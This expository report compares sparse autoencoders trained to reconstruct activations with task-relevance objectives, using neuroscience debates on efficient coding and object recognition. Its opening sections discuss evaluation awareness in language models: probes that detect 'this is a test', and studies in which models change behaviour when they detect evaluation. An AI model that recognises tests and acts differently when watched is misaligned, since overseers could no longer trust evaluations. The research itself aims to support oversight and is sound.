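# Reconstruction or Task Relevance: Which Objective Finds the Features That Matter Inside AI Models?

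## What a dictionary of features is trained to do

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network. Much of the interest in it comes from the need for oversight. People who must decide whether a language model is safe to use can read its answers, but the answers leave out most of what the model computed to produce them. For example, a model might detect that a conversation is a safety test and still answer exactly as it would have otherwise, so the transcript would not show that the model had detected the test.

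Researchers often study the inside of an AI model with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that breaks the model's internal states into features from a large dictionary. They train the SAE only to rebuild those states accurately from a few features at a time, and hope that the features include whatever an overseer needs to know. Neuroscientists have long had a related argument about the brain. Some hold that nerve cells encode the statistics of what an animal sees and hears as efficiently as they can, while others hold that the tasks the animal must perform explain the code better.

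### Activations, features and neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes an activation for that token, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. We can picture the activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

A feature is a property that the network represents in its activations, such as the text being in French or a line of code containing a bug. Researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction in activation space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write an activation as the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present. The word "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues work with "properties to which a sufficiently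 large network would reliably dedicate a neuron", and admit that this is slightly circular. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, add a condition: a feature must be causally relevant to the expression of the concept it stands for. That condition would exclude a property that the model represents but never uses. An overseer may care about such a property, so the looser sense suits this report better.

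A single neuron, which is one number in the list, usually does not correspond to a single feature. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation for such mixtures is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect by training a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Directions packed this way are no longer at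 right angles, so one active feature looks like a slight activation of others, but rare features are seldom active together, so the interference does little harm. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which leaves room for many features. In a network packed like this, each neuron helps represent many features. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and mixed neurons do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues give a case with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, where the network predicts better if the neuron fires for two of the features than if it fires for one.

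### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

If activations are sums of a few directions drawn from a long list, one could try to recover the list from the activations alone. This problem is called sparse coding, and vision scientists posed it earlier for natural images. An SAE is a fast, approximate way to solve it.

Researchers first run the language model over a large body of text and record the activations at one layer. Call one such activation x.

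1. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and sets negative results to zero. The output is the sparse code z. It has many more entries than x, and after training most of them are zero for any given token.
2. The decoder multiplies z by the dictionary D, a matrix whose columns are directions in activation space. The product Dz is a weighted sum of those columns, with the entries of z as the weights.
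3. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together so as to lower, on average over the recorded activations, the loss

   ||x − Dz||² + λ||z||₁

(Most versions also add a constant vector to Dz, which changes nothing in the argument.)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation x and its reconstruction. It would be of little use alone because, with more directions than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to reconstruct x exactly, and the term doesn't favour any of them. The second term is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of z, multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. It favours codes with few and small entries. Counting the non-zero entries would measure sparsity more directly, but the count stays flat under small changes in z, so it provides no gradient for training. Researchers also fix the length of each column of D at one or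 include the length in the penalty. Otherwise, training could lower the loss by shrinking z and scaling up D to match, without making z any sparser.

A little algebra shows what this loss pays for. Suppose that x extends a distance a along some direction that is perpendicular to every other direction in use. If the dictionary lacks that direction, the error is a². If the dictionary has it and gives it weight z, the cost is (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2. The saving is then (a − λ/2)², provided that a exceeds λ/2, and otherwise there is none. For a feature that is present in a fraction p of tokens, always at strength a, the average saving is

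p(a − λ/2)²

Real features are not perpendicular and real encoders make mistakes, so the formula is only a guide. Still, it has just two properties of the feature in it, how often it occurs and how large it is in the activation. A feature for "this is a test" gets into the dictionary on those terms or not at all, and texts in which an AI model is undergoing a test are presumably rare in a general corpus. (The algebra also shows a known defect: the best weight is λ/2 too small. Some later designs avoid it. The top-k SAE, for example, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z.)

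The loss does not include later layers. Bricken and colleagues chose this deliberately and state that they do not use a direction's downstream effects on the model's output, which left those effects available as an independent check on the features found. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, consider this a flaw because the objective covers one layer's activations in isolation and ignores the computations that produced them or will use them. The SAE also gets no labels for what an overseer wants to know, such as which texts are tests or which answers are lies.

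The encoder adds its own bias. Classical sparse coding searches for the best z separately for each input, whereas an SAE computes z in a single pass. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that this restricts which concepts an SAE can find. An encoder of the kind above can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from the others, and in the paper's experiments SAEs missed concepts whose arrangement did not fit the encoder. A property missing from a dictionary may therefore still be present in the model.

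### Explained variance

The usual score for a reconstruction is explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures. It equals one minus the ratio of the average squared error to the average squared distance of activations from their mean. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and a dictionary that always returned the mean activation would score 0%.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model. The largest had about 34 million dictionary entries, about 65% of which were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. In all three SAEs, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token on average, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. The team calls the training loss "only a proxy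 for what we actually care about", by which they mean interpretable features that explain the model's behaviour.

Explained variance weights features the same way the loss does. If the "this is a test" feature accounts for one part in ten thousand of the variation, a dictionary can omit it and still score 99.99%. The score also poorly predicts how well the model would run on the reconstructions. A more direct check is to put the rebuilt activations back into the model and measure how much worse it predicts text. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) cites one such check on GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million entries. The model's predictions fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. This check measures damage to prediction in general, so it would not reveal the loss of one rare feature either.

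### Probes, discovery and detection

Researchers who already know which property they are looking for can detect it more directly with a probe, a simple classifier fitted to labelled activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe for "this is a test" from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They subtracted one prompt's last-token activation from the other's, averaged the differences over the pairs and scaled the average to length one to get a direction. To score a new prompt, they measured how far its activation extends along this direction.

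They then used the probe to separate ordinary user conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen test prompt as more test-like than a randomly chosen conversation; guessing gives 0.5. In all six models, which ranged from 7 to 49 billion parameters, the best layer scored above 0.7, though some other layers did worse than chance. Because benchmark questions look different from chat, a probe like this can score well by detecting format alone. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found that common probes respond overwhelmingly to the structured format of benchmarks and fail to generalise across free-form prompts.

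A probe detects a property that somebody has already named, while a dictionary can help discover properties that nobody specified in advance. Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, describe the concept as an input to detection and an output of discovery. They argue that SAEs are strong at discovery even if they are weaker than other tools at acting on known concepts. Barez and colleagues give much the same practical advice. An overseer who suspects that models recognise tests may be able to build a probe in an afternoon from 16 pairs of prompts. An overseer who had never thought of this would not know to write those pairs, but a dictionary might reveal the feature if it was there and someone noticed it among millions of entries.

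### What "task-relevant" can mean

Critics of reconstruction often say that a dictionary should hold the task-relevant features. The phrase covers several different demands.

In neuroscience, a variable is relevant if it helps an animal with its own tasks, such as finding food, avoiding a predator or recognising a face. The nearest equivalent in a language model is output relevance, which is how much a feature affects the model's output. Researchers measure it by removing or amplifying the feature and checking whether the output changes. Oversight relevance is how much a feature helps to answer an overseer's question. It depends on who is asking and why, so it cannot be measured from the model alone.

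A feature can have oversight relevance without output relevance, as when a model represents "this is a test" but does not act on it. Deleting the feature would leave every answer the same, but an overseer would still want to know about it. A model that can tell tests from real use has the information it would need to behave differently in the two. The overseer has watched it on only a limited set of prompts, and it might start to use that information on a longer task or after more training. Evaluators already take signs of this recognition seriously. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often stated that it was being tested.

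Real models come close to matching the example. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognising an evaluation, saying so, and acting on it, and the evidence suggests that these often diverge. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked models whether they were under developer oversight and then reworded the questions. One Gemma model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, while a probe on the activations kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. Heidari and colleagues found almost no prompt-by-prompt link between the probe's score and whether the model mentioned a test.

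Other results point the opposite way. Abdelnabi and Salem report in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) that reasoning models sometimes change their behaviour when they detect a test. Nayan and colleagues pushed the activations of a Llama model towards "evaluation" or "deployment" at three layers. This changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, with the push towards "evaluation" raising it. Random directions had no such effect. Heidari and colleagues got models to talk more often about being tested by adding the probe's direction to their activations, but at full strength the added vector was as long as an average activation. These experiments show that later layers can respond to the direction, but not how much they respond at the strengths that occur naturally, which is what determines whether a feature has output relevance in ordinary use. The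 feature with no effect at all is best treated as a limiting case.

The possible training goals differ in how they treat a feature that the model's output does not depend on. Training a dictionary end to end, to keep the output unchanged, does not reward including such a feature. Training it to reconstruct the model's activations does, but only in proportion to the feature's frequency and size. Neither goal refers to the overseer, so a dictionary trained only to reconstruct may or may not contain the variables that oversight needs.

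"Contain" could mean that a single entry is active only when the property is present. It could also mean that the information is spread over hundreds of entries, in which case only someone who already had labels could put it back together, and the dictionary would have failed at discovery. A small trial by Nayan and colleagues on a Gemma model with one billion parameters looks more like the second case. No dictionary entry had a cosine similarity above 0.20 with the probe's direction (1 would mean the same direction), and most of the entries that differed strongly between test and deployment prompts tracked formatting. They call the trial exploratory, which is appropriate for a test of one small model.

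## The case that neurons encode the statistics of their input

Vision scientists trained dictionaries to reconstruct their input in the 1990s, more than two decades before anyone did so with large language models. They wanted to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond as they do. Their explanation is part of efficient coding, the wider theory that neurons convey as much information about natural input as their limits allow. Supporters accept that animals have tasks to perform, but argue that the regularities of natural light and sound explain much of what neurons respond to, whatever the animal is doing.

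### Redundancy reduction

Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, considered three possible functions of sensory relays, the places where nerve cells receive signals that began in a sense organ and pass them on. Relays might detect "passwords", stimuli with a special significance for the animal, such as the small moving object that makes a frog turn and snap. They might act as filters that the rest of the nervous system can adjust. Or they might recode sensory messages to make them less redundant while losing little information. Barlow gave most of the chapter to this third idea, but thought all three could be true at once.

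Redundancy has an exact meaning here, which Barlow took from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. If a message carries H bits on average and lasts for a time T, and the channel could carry C bits per unit of time, then

redundancy = 1 − H/(CT)

Redundancy is the share of a channel's capacity that the message leaves unused. Raw sensory input is highly redundant. For example, neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so if each point had its own nerve fibre, neighbouring fibres would carry mostly the same information.

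Barlow worked through an example of a relay with two incoming fibres, A and B, and two outgoing fibres, X and Y. In any short interval, each fibre carries either one impulse or none. Suppose that in 1,000 intervals neither input fires in 900, both fire in 60, A fires alone in 39 and B fires alone in 1. The code that uses the fewest impulses sends none for the most common input and two for the rarest, which is B alone. The other two inputs get one impulse each, say X for A alone and Y for both together. The relay now sends 101 impulses where it received 160, and later cells still receive a different output for each input. X fires exactly when A and B differ, so an experimenter who tested A and B one at a time would struggle to describe what X responds to.

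Barlow thought that a redundancy-reducing code also helps with learning. An animal that has just been punished has to work out which of a huge number of sensory patterns came before the punishment. The code uses few impulses for common patterns and many for rare ones, so the animal can start with patterns about as frequent as the punishment. But the code makes some other tasks harder, such as controlling the size of the pupil. The brain needs the average light level for this, and the code tends to subtract that kind of quantity.

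### Whitening in the retina and thalamus

Most early tests of the theory concerned the correlation between pairs of points in an image. Broad variations in brightness carry far more power than fine detail. Turner, Sanchez Giraldo and colleagues write in *Stimulus- and goal-oriented frameworks for understanding natural vision* that power falls on average with the square of spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles per unit of distance. Whitening flattens this spectrum so that every frequency has equal power and the outputs no longer correlate.

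Retinal ganglion cells, which send the eye's output to the brain, have a structure suited to this. Each has a receptive field, the region of the scene in which light affects its firing, and the field has a centre and a surround with opposite effects. In a simple model, the cell's response is

x = s − Σ wₙsₙ

where s is the light at the centre, the sₙ are the light levels nearby and the weights wₙ make the sum a good prediction of s. In a uniform region the prediction succeeds and the cell stays near its resting rate, while at an edge it fails and the response changes. Whitening has a cost, because boosting fine detail also boosts the noise from the light receptors. The theory therefore predicts that the surround should weaken or vanish when noise is high, as in dim light. The signals then pass to the lateral geniculate nucleus, the part of the thalamus that relays them to the cortex. Olshausen,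 in *Theory of efficient coding and inferential computation*, cites recordings from 1996 by Dan and colleagues as evidence of whitening there.

Efficient coding has also predicted the responses of single cells. A noiseless neuron with a limited range carries the most information if it uses all its response levels equally often. Its response to a given contrast should then be proportional to the share of natural contrasts that are lower. The textbook chapter *Principles of perceptual representation* describes how Laughlin (1981) estimated this predicted curve from images of the blowfly's surroundings and compared it with the responses of cells in the fly's eye. The two agreed closely, and the prediction had no free parameters.

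The evidence for whitening has become more mixed as experiments have used more natural stimuli. Karamanlis, Khani and colleagues (2024), in *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes*, recorded from marmoset retinas while showing them photographs that shifted along the paths of real marmoset eye movements. OFF midget cells, a type of ganglion cell, removed much of the correlation in the images. ON parasol cells removed almost none, and for close pairs of them more than 20% of the information in a single cell could be redundant. The team found a similar split among cell types in mice. The most correlated cells were also the most reliable, which weakens the efficient-coding explanation that repetition protects against noise. The team suggests that the shared firing helps to signal a relevant feature such as local contrast, which sounds more like Barlow's passwords.

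*Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli* (2026) also provides mixed evidence for the theory. Cells strengthened their surrounds when the stimulus changed from white noise to natural scenes, as the theory predicts, but in three of the four types studied this did little to whiten their responses to natural movies. Whitening therefore describes some retinal cells well but does not work as a general rule.

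Even perfect whitening would leave much of an image's structure in place, because it removes only pairwise correlations, and edges depend on how larger groups of points vary together. *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System* (2022) proposes that the primary visual cortex, or V1, deals with this remaining structure. Whitening also does not determine which features the neurons should represent. Rotating a set of whitened signals, so that each new signal is a mixture of the old ones, gives signals that are still uncorrelated and have equal variance, so some further requirement is needed to select one set of directions.

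### Sparse coding of natural images

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, proposed that this requirement is sparseness. They wanted to explain the simple cells of V1, which respond to a bar or edge at a particular place, orientation and scale. Earlier learning methods had failed to produce a full set of filters with all three properties.

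Their data came from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, which they cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They modelled each patch I as a weighted sum of 192 small images φᵢ, with weights aᵢ, and minimised

E = Σ [I − Σ aᵢφᵢ]² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

This has the same two parts as the SAE loss, a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty. Here σ is a scaling constant. The researchers tried three versions of S, including the absolute value that the SAE loss uses, and all gave similar results.

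Training alternated between two steps.

1. With the dictionary held fixed, the algorithm found the weights that minimised E for a given patch. A weight grows if its φᵢ matches the patch, shrinks if overlapping dictionary entries already account for the same structure, and feels a steady pull towards zero from the penalty.
2. With the weights held fixed, the algorithm changed each φᵢ slightly, in proportion to the average of aᵢ(I − Î), where Î is the reconstruction. Each entry thus moved towards whatever the reconstruction had missed in the patches where that entry was active.

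The algorithm updated the dictionary after every 100 patches and rescaled each entry so that all the weights kept equal variance. After about 4,000 updates, nearly all the entries were small oriented patterns of light and dark stripes, at various positions and scales. Their average bandwidth, the range of spatial frequencies to which they respond, was 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 for real simple cells. The patterns were 1.3 times as long as wide, compared with about twice for the cells. The reconstruction explained about 90% of the variance. In separate tests on artificial images built from known sparse components, the method recovered those components.

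Reconstruction alone would not have given this result. Principal components analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, and no other set of directions of the same size reconstructs the data with less squared error. When Olshausen and Field applied PCA to image patches, the components spread across the whole patch, and most of them did not resemble any known cortical cell. Noise with the same power spectrum as natural images gave components that looked identical. PCA uses only pairwise correlations, so it misses whatever distinguishes an edge from such noise.

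The result also depended on how the researchers prepared the images before training. They whitened the images because squared error on raw images gives most weight to broad variations in brightness, and they also filtered out the very highest frequencies. The dictionary that resembled V1 was therefore good at reconstructing images whose frequencies the researchers had already reweighted.

Independent component analysis (ICA) produces similar filters with a different objective. It finds a linear transformation of the image that makes the outputs as statistically independent as possible, which is a stronger condition than making them uncorrelated. The agreement between the two methods suggests that the filters reflect structure in natural images rather than a quirk of one algorithm. It also means that we cannot infer from the shape of the filters which of the two objectives, if either, the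 cortex follows.

Recordings of neural activity provide separate evidence. A population code is sparse if each stimulus activates only a small share of the neurons. *Sparse models for Computer Vision* (Perrinet, 2015) lists several studies that observed sparse responses to natural stimuli in the cortex, including Vinje and Gallant's (2000) recordings from V1. Simple cells are also more selective for orientation than a linear filter would be. Sparse coding predicts this because the dictionary entry that best matches an edge suppresses the entries that overlap with it.

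### Objections to sparse coding as an account of V1

Sparse firing by itself does not show that the cortex has optimised for sparseness, since neurons might fire rarely just to save energy. *Inference via Sparse Coding in a Hierarchical Vision Model* (Bowren, Sanchez-Giraldo and Schwartz, 2021), which favours sparse coding, cites a dissent by Berkes and colleagues (2009), who found that responses in the visual cortex of ferrets became less sparse as the animals gained visual experience. In a network learning a sparse code, responses should become more sparse. Sparse coding therefore did badly on a more direct test than one based on the shape of the filters.

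Other critics object that the filters are more uniform than real cells. But Turner and colleagues report that a stricter form of sparseness, which limits how many units can be active at once, produces filters that better match the full variety of receptive fields in macaques.

Researchers also dispute whether real neurons could run the algorithm. Olshausen and Field argued that a network with local connections could carry out both steps. Critics object that the learning rule requires a synapse to have information about the receptive fields of many other neurons, some far away. Perrinet cites later models by Zylberberg and colleagues and by Hunt and colleagues as more realistic implementations. These models make the theory feasible, though they do not show that V1 works this way.

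The theory also covers only part of the visual system. Olshausen and Field acknowledged that they had not explained why some simple cells prefer one direction of motion, or the highly nonlinear responses of cells at later stages. Researchers have since tried adding these stages. Bowren and colleagues took a model of V2, the area after V1, and replaced its final ICA stage with sparse coding. The ICA version was better at three classification tasks: separating figure from ground, recognising textures and judging the angle between two lines. Sparse coding came closer to V2's measured sensitivity to texture, and only sparse coding could fill in deleted regions of an image. Increasing the sparsity let it fill in larger gaps but made ordinary reconstruction worse.

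The most basic difficulty is that the cortex doesn't compress. Barlow (2001), in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, noted that the two optic nerves carry fibres from just over two million ganglion cells, while V1 alone has about a billion neurons, so capacity probably rises along the pathway. Since later stages cannot create information about the scene, redundancy must rise too, and Barlow concluded that the original hypothesis had overemphasised compression.

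Barlow added that a compressed code would serve the brain badly. To learn that a certain sight predicts danger, an animal needs to estimate how often that sight occurs. In a compressed code, most neurons help represent many different things, so no neuron's activity gives a clean count of any one of them. Ten on-off neurons can give each of 1,024 events its own pattern, but in the simpler of two models he cites, counting those events reliably would take about as many neurons as there are events.

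This argument counts against compression but supports sparse codes, which can use many neurons as long as few are active at a time. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, had already studied dictionaries with more entries than the input has dimensions as a possible strategy for V1. Barlow still found very sparse representations attractive, because a rarely active neuron's activity is informative and easy for other cells to use. But he no longer thought one code was best for all purposes. He wrote that "the best way to code information depends enormously on the use", which he and the psychologist Fred Attneave, who had the same idea in the 1950s, had at first failed to appreciate.

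### Three meanings of "efficient"

Supporters of efficient coding disagree about whether an efficient code should be decorrelated, be sparse, or devote most of its resources to the features that vary most. Hermundstad, Briguglio and colleagues (2014), in *Variance predicts salience in central sensory processing*, showed that the choice between decorrelating and favoring the most variable features can depend on where noise enters.

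Their argument uses a simple model. Several channels carry signals with standard deviations s₁, s₂ and so on. Each channel k picks up input noise of standard deviation n, multiplies signal and noise by a gain gₖ, and then adds output noise of standard deviation m. If all of these are Gaussian, the channel conveys

½ log₂[1 + gₖ²sₖ² / (gₖ²n² + m²)]

bits per sample. The system has a limited budget for total output power, which is the sum of gₖ²(sₖ² + n²).

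Without input noise, the information depends only on gₖ²sₖ², and the best gains give every channel the same output power. Each gain is then proportional to 1/sₖ, so a signal that varies ten times as much gets a tenth of the gain, which whitens the output. When input noise is large compared with the signals, raising the gain also amplifies the noise, and the weakest signals add too little information to justify the power they would use. The best gain then increases with sₖ. Hermundstad and colleagues propose that the cortex is in this second situation because it has to estimate complex features from a few noisy samples.

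They tested the idea on human vision. They took patches from 724 photographs, whitened them, turned every pixel black or white, and measured nine statistics of two-by-two blocks, such as how strongly horizontal neighbours agree. They then made artificial textures that isolated these statistics and asked four people to find a textured region that appeared for 120 milliseconds. The more a statistic varied across natural patches, the easier it was to see. After the team adjusted one overall scale, the cosine similarity between variability and sensitivity was between 0.987 and 0.999. Tesileanu, Conte and colleagues extended the comparison to 66 dimensions of greyscale texture in *Efficient coding of natural scene statistics predicts discrimination thresholds for grayscale textures* (2020), and *Rat sensitivity to multipoint statistics is predicted by efficient coding* (2021) extended it to rats.

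This is impressive for a theory with one free parameter, but the experiment measured what people could see, not what neurons did. The rule also needs an exception for statistics that vary a great deal but follow from simpler ones, because people are very poor at seeing those.

The three kinds of efficiency can lead to different features for the same data. For example, two independent features, each usually absent, might have equal variance and lie along perpendicular directions. Any rotation of these directions also satisfies whitening, and PCA cannot single out the original pair because every direction in the plane has the same variance. Only the sparse objective selects the two original features, since any mixture of them would be active more often. If the features differ in variance, PCA can separate them, but with a limited number of components it keeps the more variable ones and may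 leave out the rest. Evidence that the brain favours variable features is therefore not evidence for sparse coding, although both are often called efficient coding.

A looser definition of efficient coding would blur the dispute with the task-relevance side. *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding* (2026) describes efficient codes as favouring stimulus values that are frequent or have high behavioural relevance. Behavioural relevance depends on the animal's tasks, so under this description the statistics of the input alone no longer determine the code.

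### A deep network built from image statistics

Until recently, most of the evidence for efficient coding came from early stages of vision. In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026) asked whether the same principle could produce high-level features. They built an 11-layer network based on the variance version of the theory. Each layer first applies nine fixed filters, eight of which detect edges at different orientations. It then compresses the result onto its leading principal components, which they computed from natural images one layer at a time. The procedure uses no labels, no task, and no error signal passed back from later layers.

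After training on only 10,000 images, the early layers responded to edges and colours and the later ones to textures, shapes and objects. To test whether people could recognise the features, the team collected the images that most and least activated individual channels in the last layer. Participants saw a group of 24 images from one end of a channel's range and chose which of two other groups matched it, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

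| Network | Training | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components in every layer | 10,000 images, no labels | 87% |
| Untrained | None | 68% |
| Principal components in the last layer only | No labels | 60% |
| Supervised | One million labelled images | 96% |

The low score for the network with a trained last layer shows that variance alone is not enough. The components became recognisable only when each layer built on components from the layer before. People also responded faster to channels with higher variance (a rank correlation of 0.37), as the theory of Hermundstad and colleagues would suggest. However, the experiment used only the 50 highest-variance channels out of 256, so the 87% score covers only the features that the method ranks highest. The reaction times suggest that people would have found the others harder.

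Passi and colleagues then compared the networks with functional MRI (fMRI) recordings of the brains of eight people, who had each viewed up to 10,000 natural scenes. fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. For each layer of a network, the team fitted a linear regression from the layer's activations to the brain responses and tested it on about 1,000 held-out images. In the high-level visual cortex, the network trained on image statistics predicted responses much better than the untrained one.

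The team also built a hybrid, which first learned principal components and was then trained with ordinary supervision to classify objects. It predicted the brain better than the purely statistical network from the sixth layer onwards. With 1,000 training images, one for each object category, the hybrid clearly beat a network that had only supervised training. With 10,000 images the two were about equal. The hybrid also learned to classify objects faster and with fewer labels, and it lost little accuracy when the team froze its first five layers after the statistical stage. The advantage shrank as the number of categories grew. It vanished when the team shuffled the learned weights, so it came from the features themselves.

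These results make a good case that input statistics can provide useful features when labels are scarce, as they presumably are for a young animal. They are weaker evidence about what shapes the mature brain, because the lead in predicting brain responses had disappeared by 10,000 images. A supporter could answer that supervised training also tends to learn high-variance directions first, so both methods may learn similar features. The researchers also built edge detectors into the network, so it does not explain the V1 filters that sparse coding was meant to explain. Passi and colleagues found that supervision was still necessary for strong classification and for the best predictions of brain activity, and they propose that efficient coding and learning from tasks shape the visual system together.

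## The case that tasks explain neural representations

Efficient coding explains a neuron by the input it receives, while the rival task account explains it by what the animal has to do. If two features are equally common in natural scenes but only one helps the animal eat or stay upright in flight, then on the task account the nervous system represents that one in more detail. Turner and colleagues describe the typical evidence for this view as neurons that are highly selective for one feature and ignore others that are equally probable. The statistics of the input do not explain this preference.

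### Cells that serve one behaviour

Barlow's example of a "password" was the small moving object that makes a frog snap. Turner and colleagues describe an early study in which Lettvin and colleagues explained the types of ganglion cell in the frog's retina by how they were useful to the frog, and speculated that one class might be a "bug perceiver". For the next several decades, most researchers thought that the retina did only basic processing, such as comparing a centre with its surround, and that later areas did the processing needed for specific behaviours. Since then, physiologists have found retinal cells that respond to the orientation of an edge, the direction of motion, or the absence of an expected stimulus.

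The direction-selective cells are a good test case because their circuits extract the direction of motion, often at the expense of other information about the scene. Researchers traditionally sorted them into four subtypes, which prefer motion up, down, left and right. These directions line up with the eye movements that four of the eye's muscles produce, and the cells send their output to a brain area that helps control eye movements. Sabbah and colleagues mapped the cells across the whole mouse retina and found the four perpendicular directions only near the centre. Elsewhere, the preferred directions matched the image motion that a mouse causes by advancing, retreating, rising or falling. Both accounts explain the cells by a task, and the older one fitted the central retina well, so a plausible task can match part of the data and still be the wrong explanation.

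Flies have similar neurons. When a fly rolls to one side, the scene moves up past one eye and down past the other. Other manoeuvres produce other patterns of this image motion, which is called optic flow. Some of the fly's visual neurons respond most strongly to different directions of motion in different parts of the visual field, and each neuron's pattern of preferred directions matches the optic flow from a particular rotation or translation of the body. Turner and colleagues remark that these receptive fields would look mysterious to anyone who had not considered the fly's own movement.

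A supporter of efficient coding could reply that a flying insect produces these flow patterns all day, so they are also among the most common regularities in its input. The fly neurons alone therefore do not settle the dispute. The information that cells discard is better evidence, because a code that isolates one variable by dropping much of the scene does not convey as much information as it could.

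Turner and colleagues suggest that each account may be right about different cells. A retinal cell whose output serves many later circuits would do best with a general-purpose code, as efficient coding predicts. A cell that sends its output to a centre for eye movements or for the daily rhythm can specialise. On this view, the visual cortex is harder to explain because its neurons contribute to many behaviours, so researchers cannot simply identify a single behaviour that each cell serves.

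### Object recognition and IT cortex

In primates, signals for recognising objects pass along the ventral stream, from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal (IT) cortex. A simple readout of IT activity can identify an object despite changes in its position, size and pose. But researchers had little success describing what single IT neurons respond to, and models built from first principles failed to match the neurons' responses.

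In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues looked for artificial networks that could recognise objects, then checked whether the networks' internal responses resembled those in the brain. The researchers recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 while two macaques viewed 5,760 images of objects from eight categories, such as boats, faces and chairs. The objects varied widely in position, size and pose, and each appeared on an unrelated natural background.

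The team then scored almost 6,000 small convolutional networks, which apply the same filters at every position in an image, on two measures.

1. For recognition, they trained a linear classifier on the network's top layer and tested how often it chose the right category.
2. For similarity to the brain, they used linear regression to find the weighted sum of the network's outputs that best matched each IT site, and tested the prediction on new images. The score was the share of the site's explainable variance that the weighted sum predicted, leaving out the part that varied randomly between repeats of an image.

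The networks that recognised objects better also predicted IT better. The correlation was 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen settings and 0.78 among those optimised for recognition. The best of the optimised networks predicted IT as well as networks selected directly for predicting IT.

The team next built a stronger, four-layer network, using images of different objects from those in the test set. It matched the accuracy of the IT recordings at recognising the test objects. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. Its third layer predicted 51.7% in V4, against 34.1% for the best alternative. The V4 result is more striking because V4 neurons are not very selective for categories and the optimisation made no reference to V4.

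Yamins and colleagues also scored a hypothetical observer given only each image's category. It predicted IT responses better than chance but much worse than the network did, and it predicted essentially nothing in V4. So category signals in IT do not fully explain the network's success. The team concluded that recognition performance and a layered architecture together produce IT-like responses, and that neither is enough alone.

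They inferred that selection for performance had directly shaped the visual system, but their comparison was not designed to test this. The networks differed in how well they recognised objects, and the team included no deep network that had learned to do something else. The experiment therefore shows that recognition is a good guide for finding IT-like networks, but another objective might have been just as good.

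### Supervised and unsupervised models of IT

Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, compared different kinds of training. They tested 37 model representations on 96 images, using fMRI from people and cell recordings from monkeys. For each model and brain, they tabulated how differently it responded to every pair of images, then measured the rank correlation between the model's table and the brain's. This method compares the overall arrangement of the images, so it does not require matching single units to single neurons.

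Because of noise in the human data, even a perfect model would score somewhere between 0.26 and 0.48. A combination of 27 models with little or no supervision scored 0.17, while a deep network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs scored 0.24 at its best layer. In monkeys, the deep network scored 0.29 and the combination 0.25, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The gap arose largely because IT groups things by category. It separates animate from inanimate things, and it groups human faces with the faces of other animals, although they look very different. None of the 27 models reproduced these groupings, but the deep network partly did. The researchers then trained three classifiers on the network's features to detect animate things, faces and bodies, and weighted the classifiers and the network's layers to fit the brain data. The combined model scored 0.38 on held-out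 images, well within the range for a perfect model. They concluded that IT emphasises the distinctions that matter for behaviour, and that a model needs supervised training to capture this.

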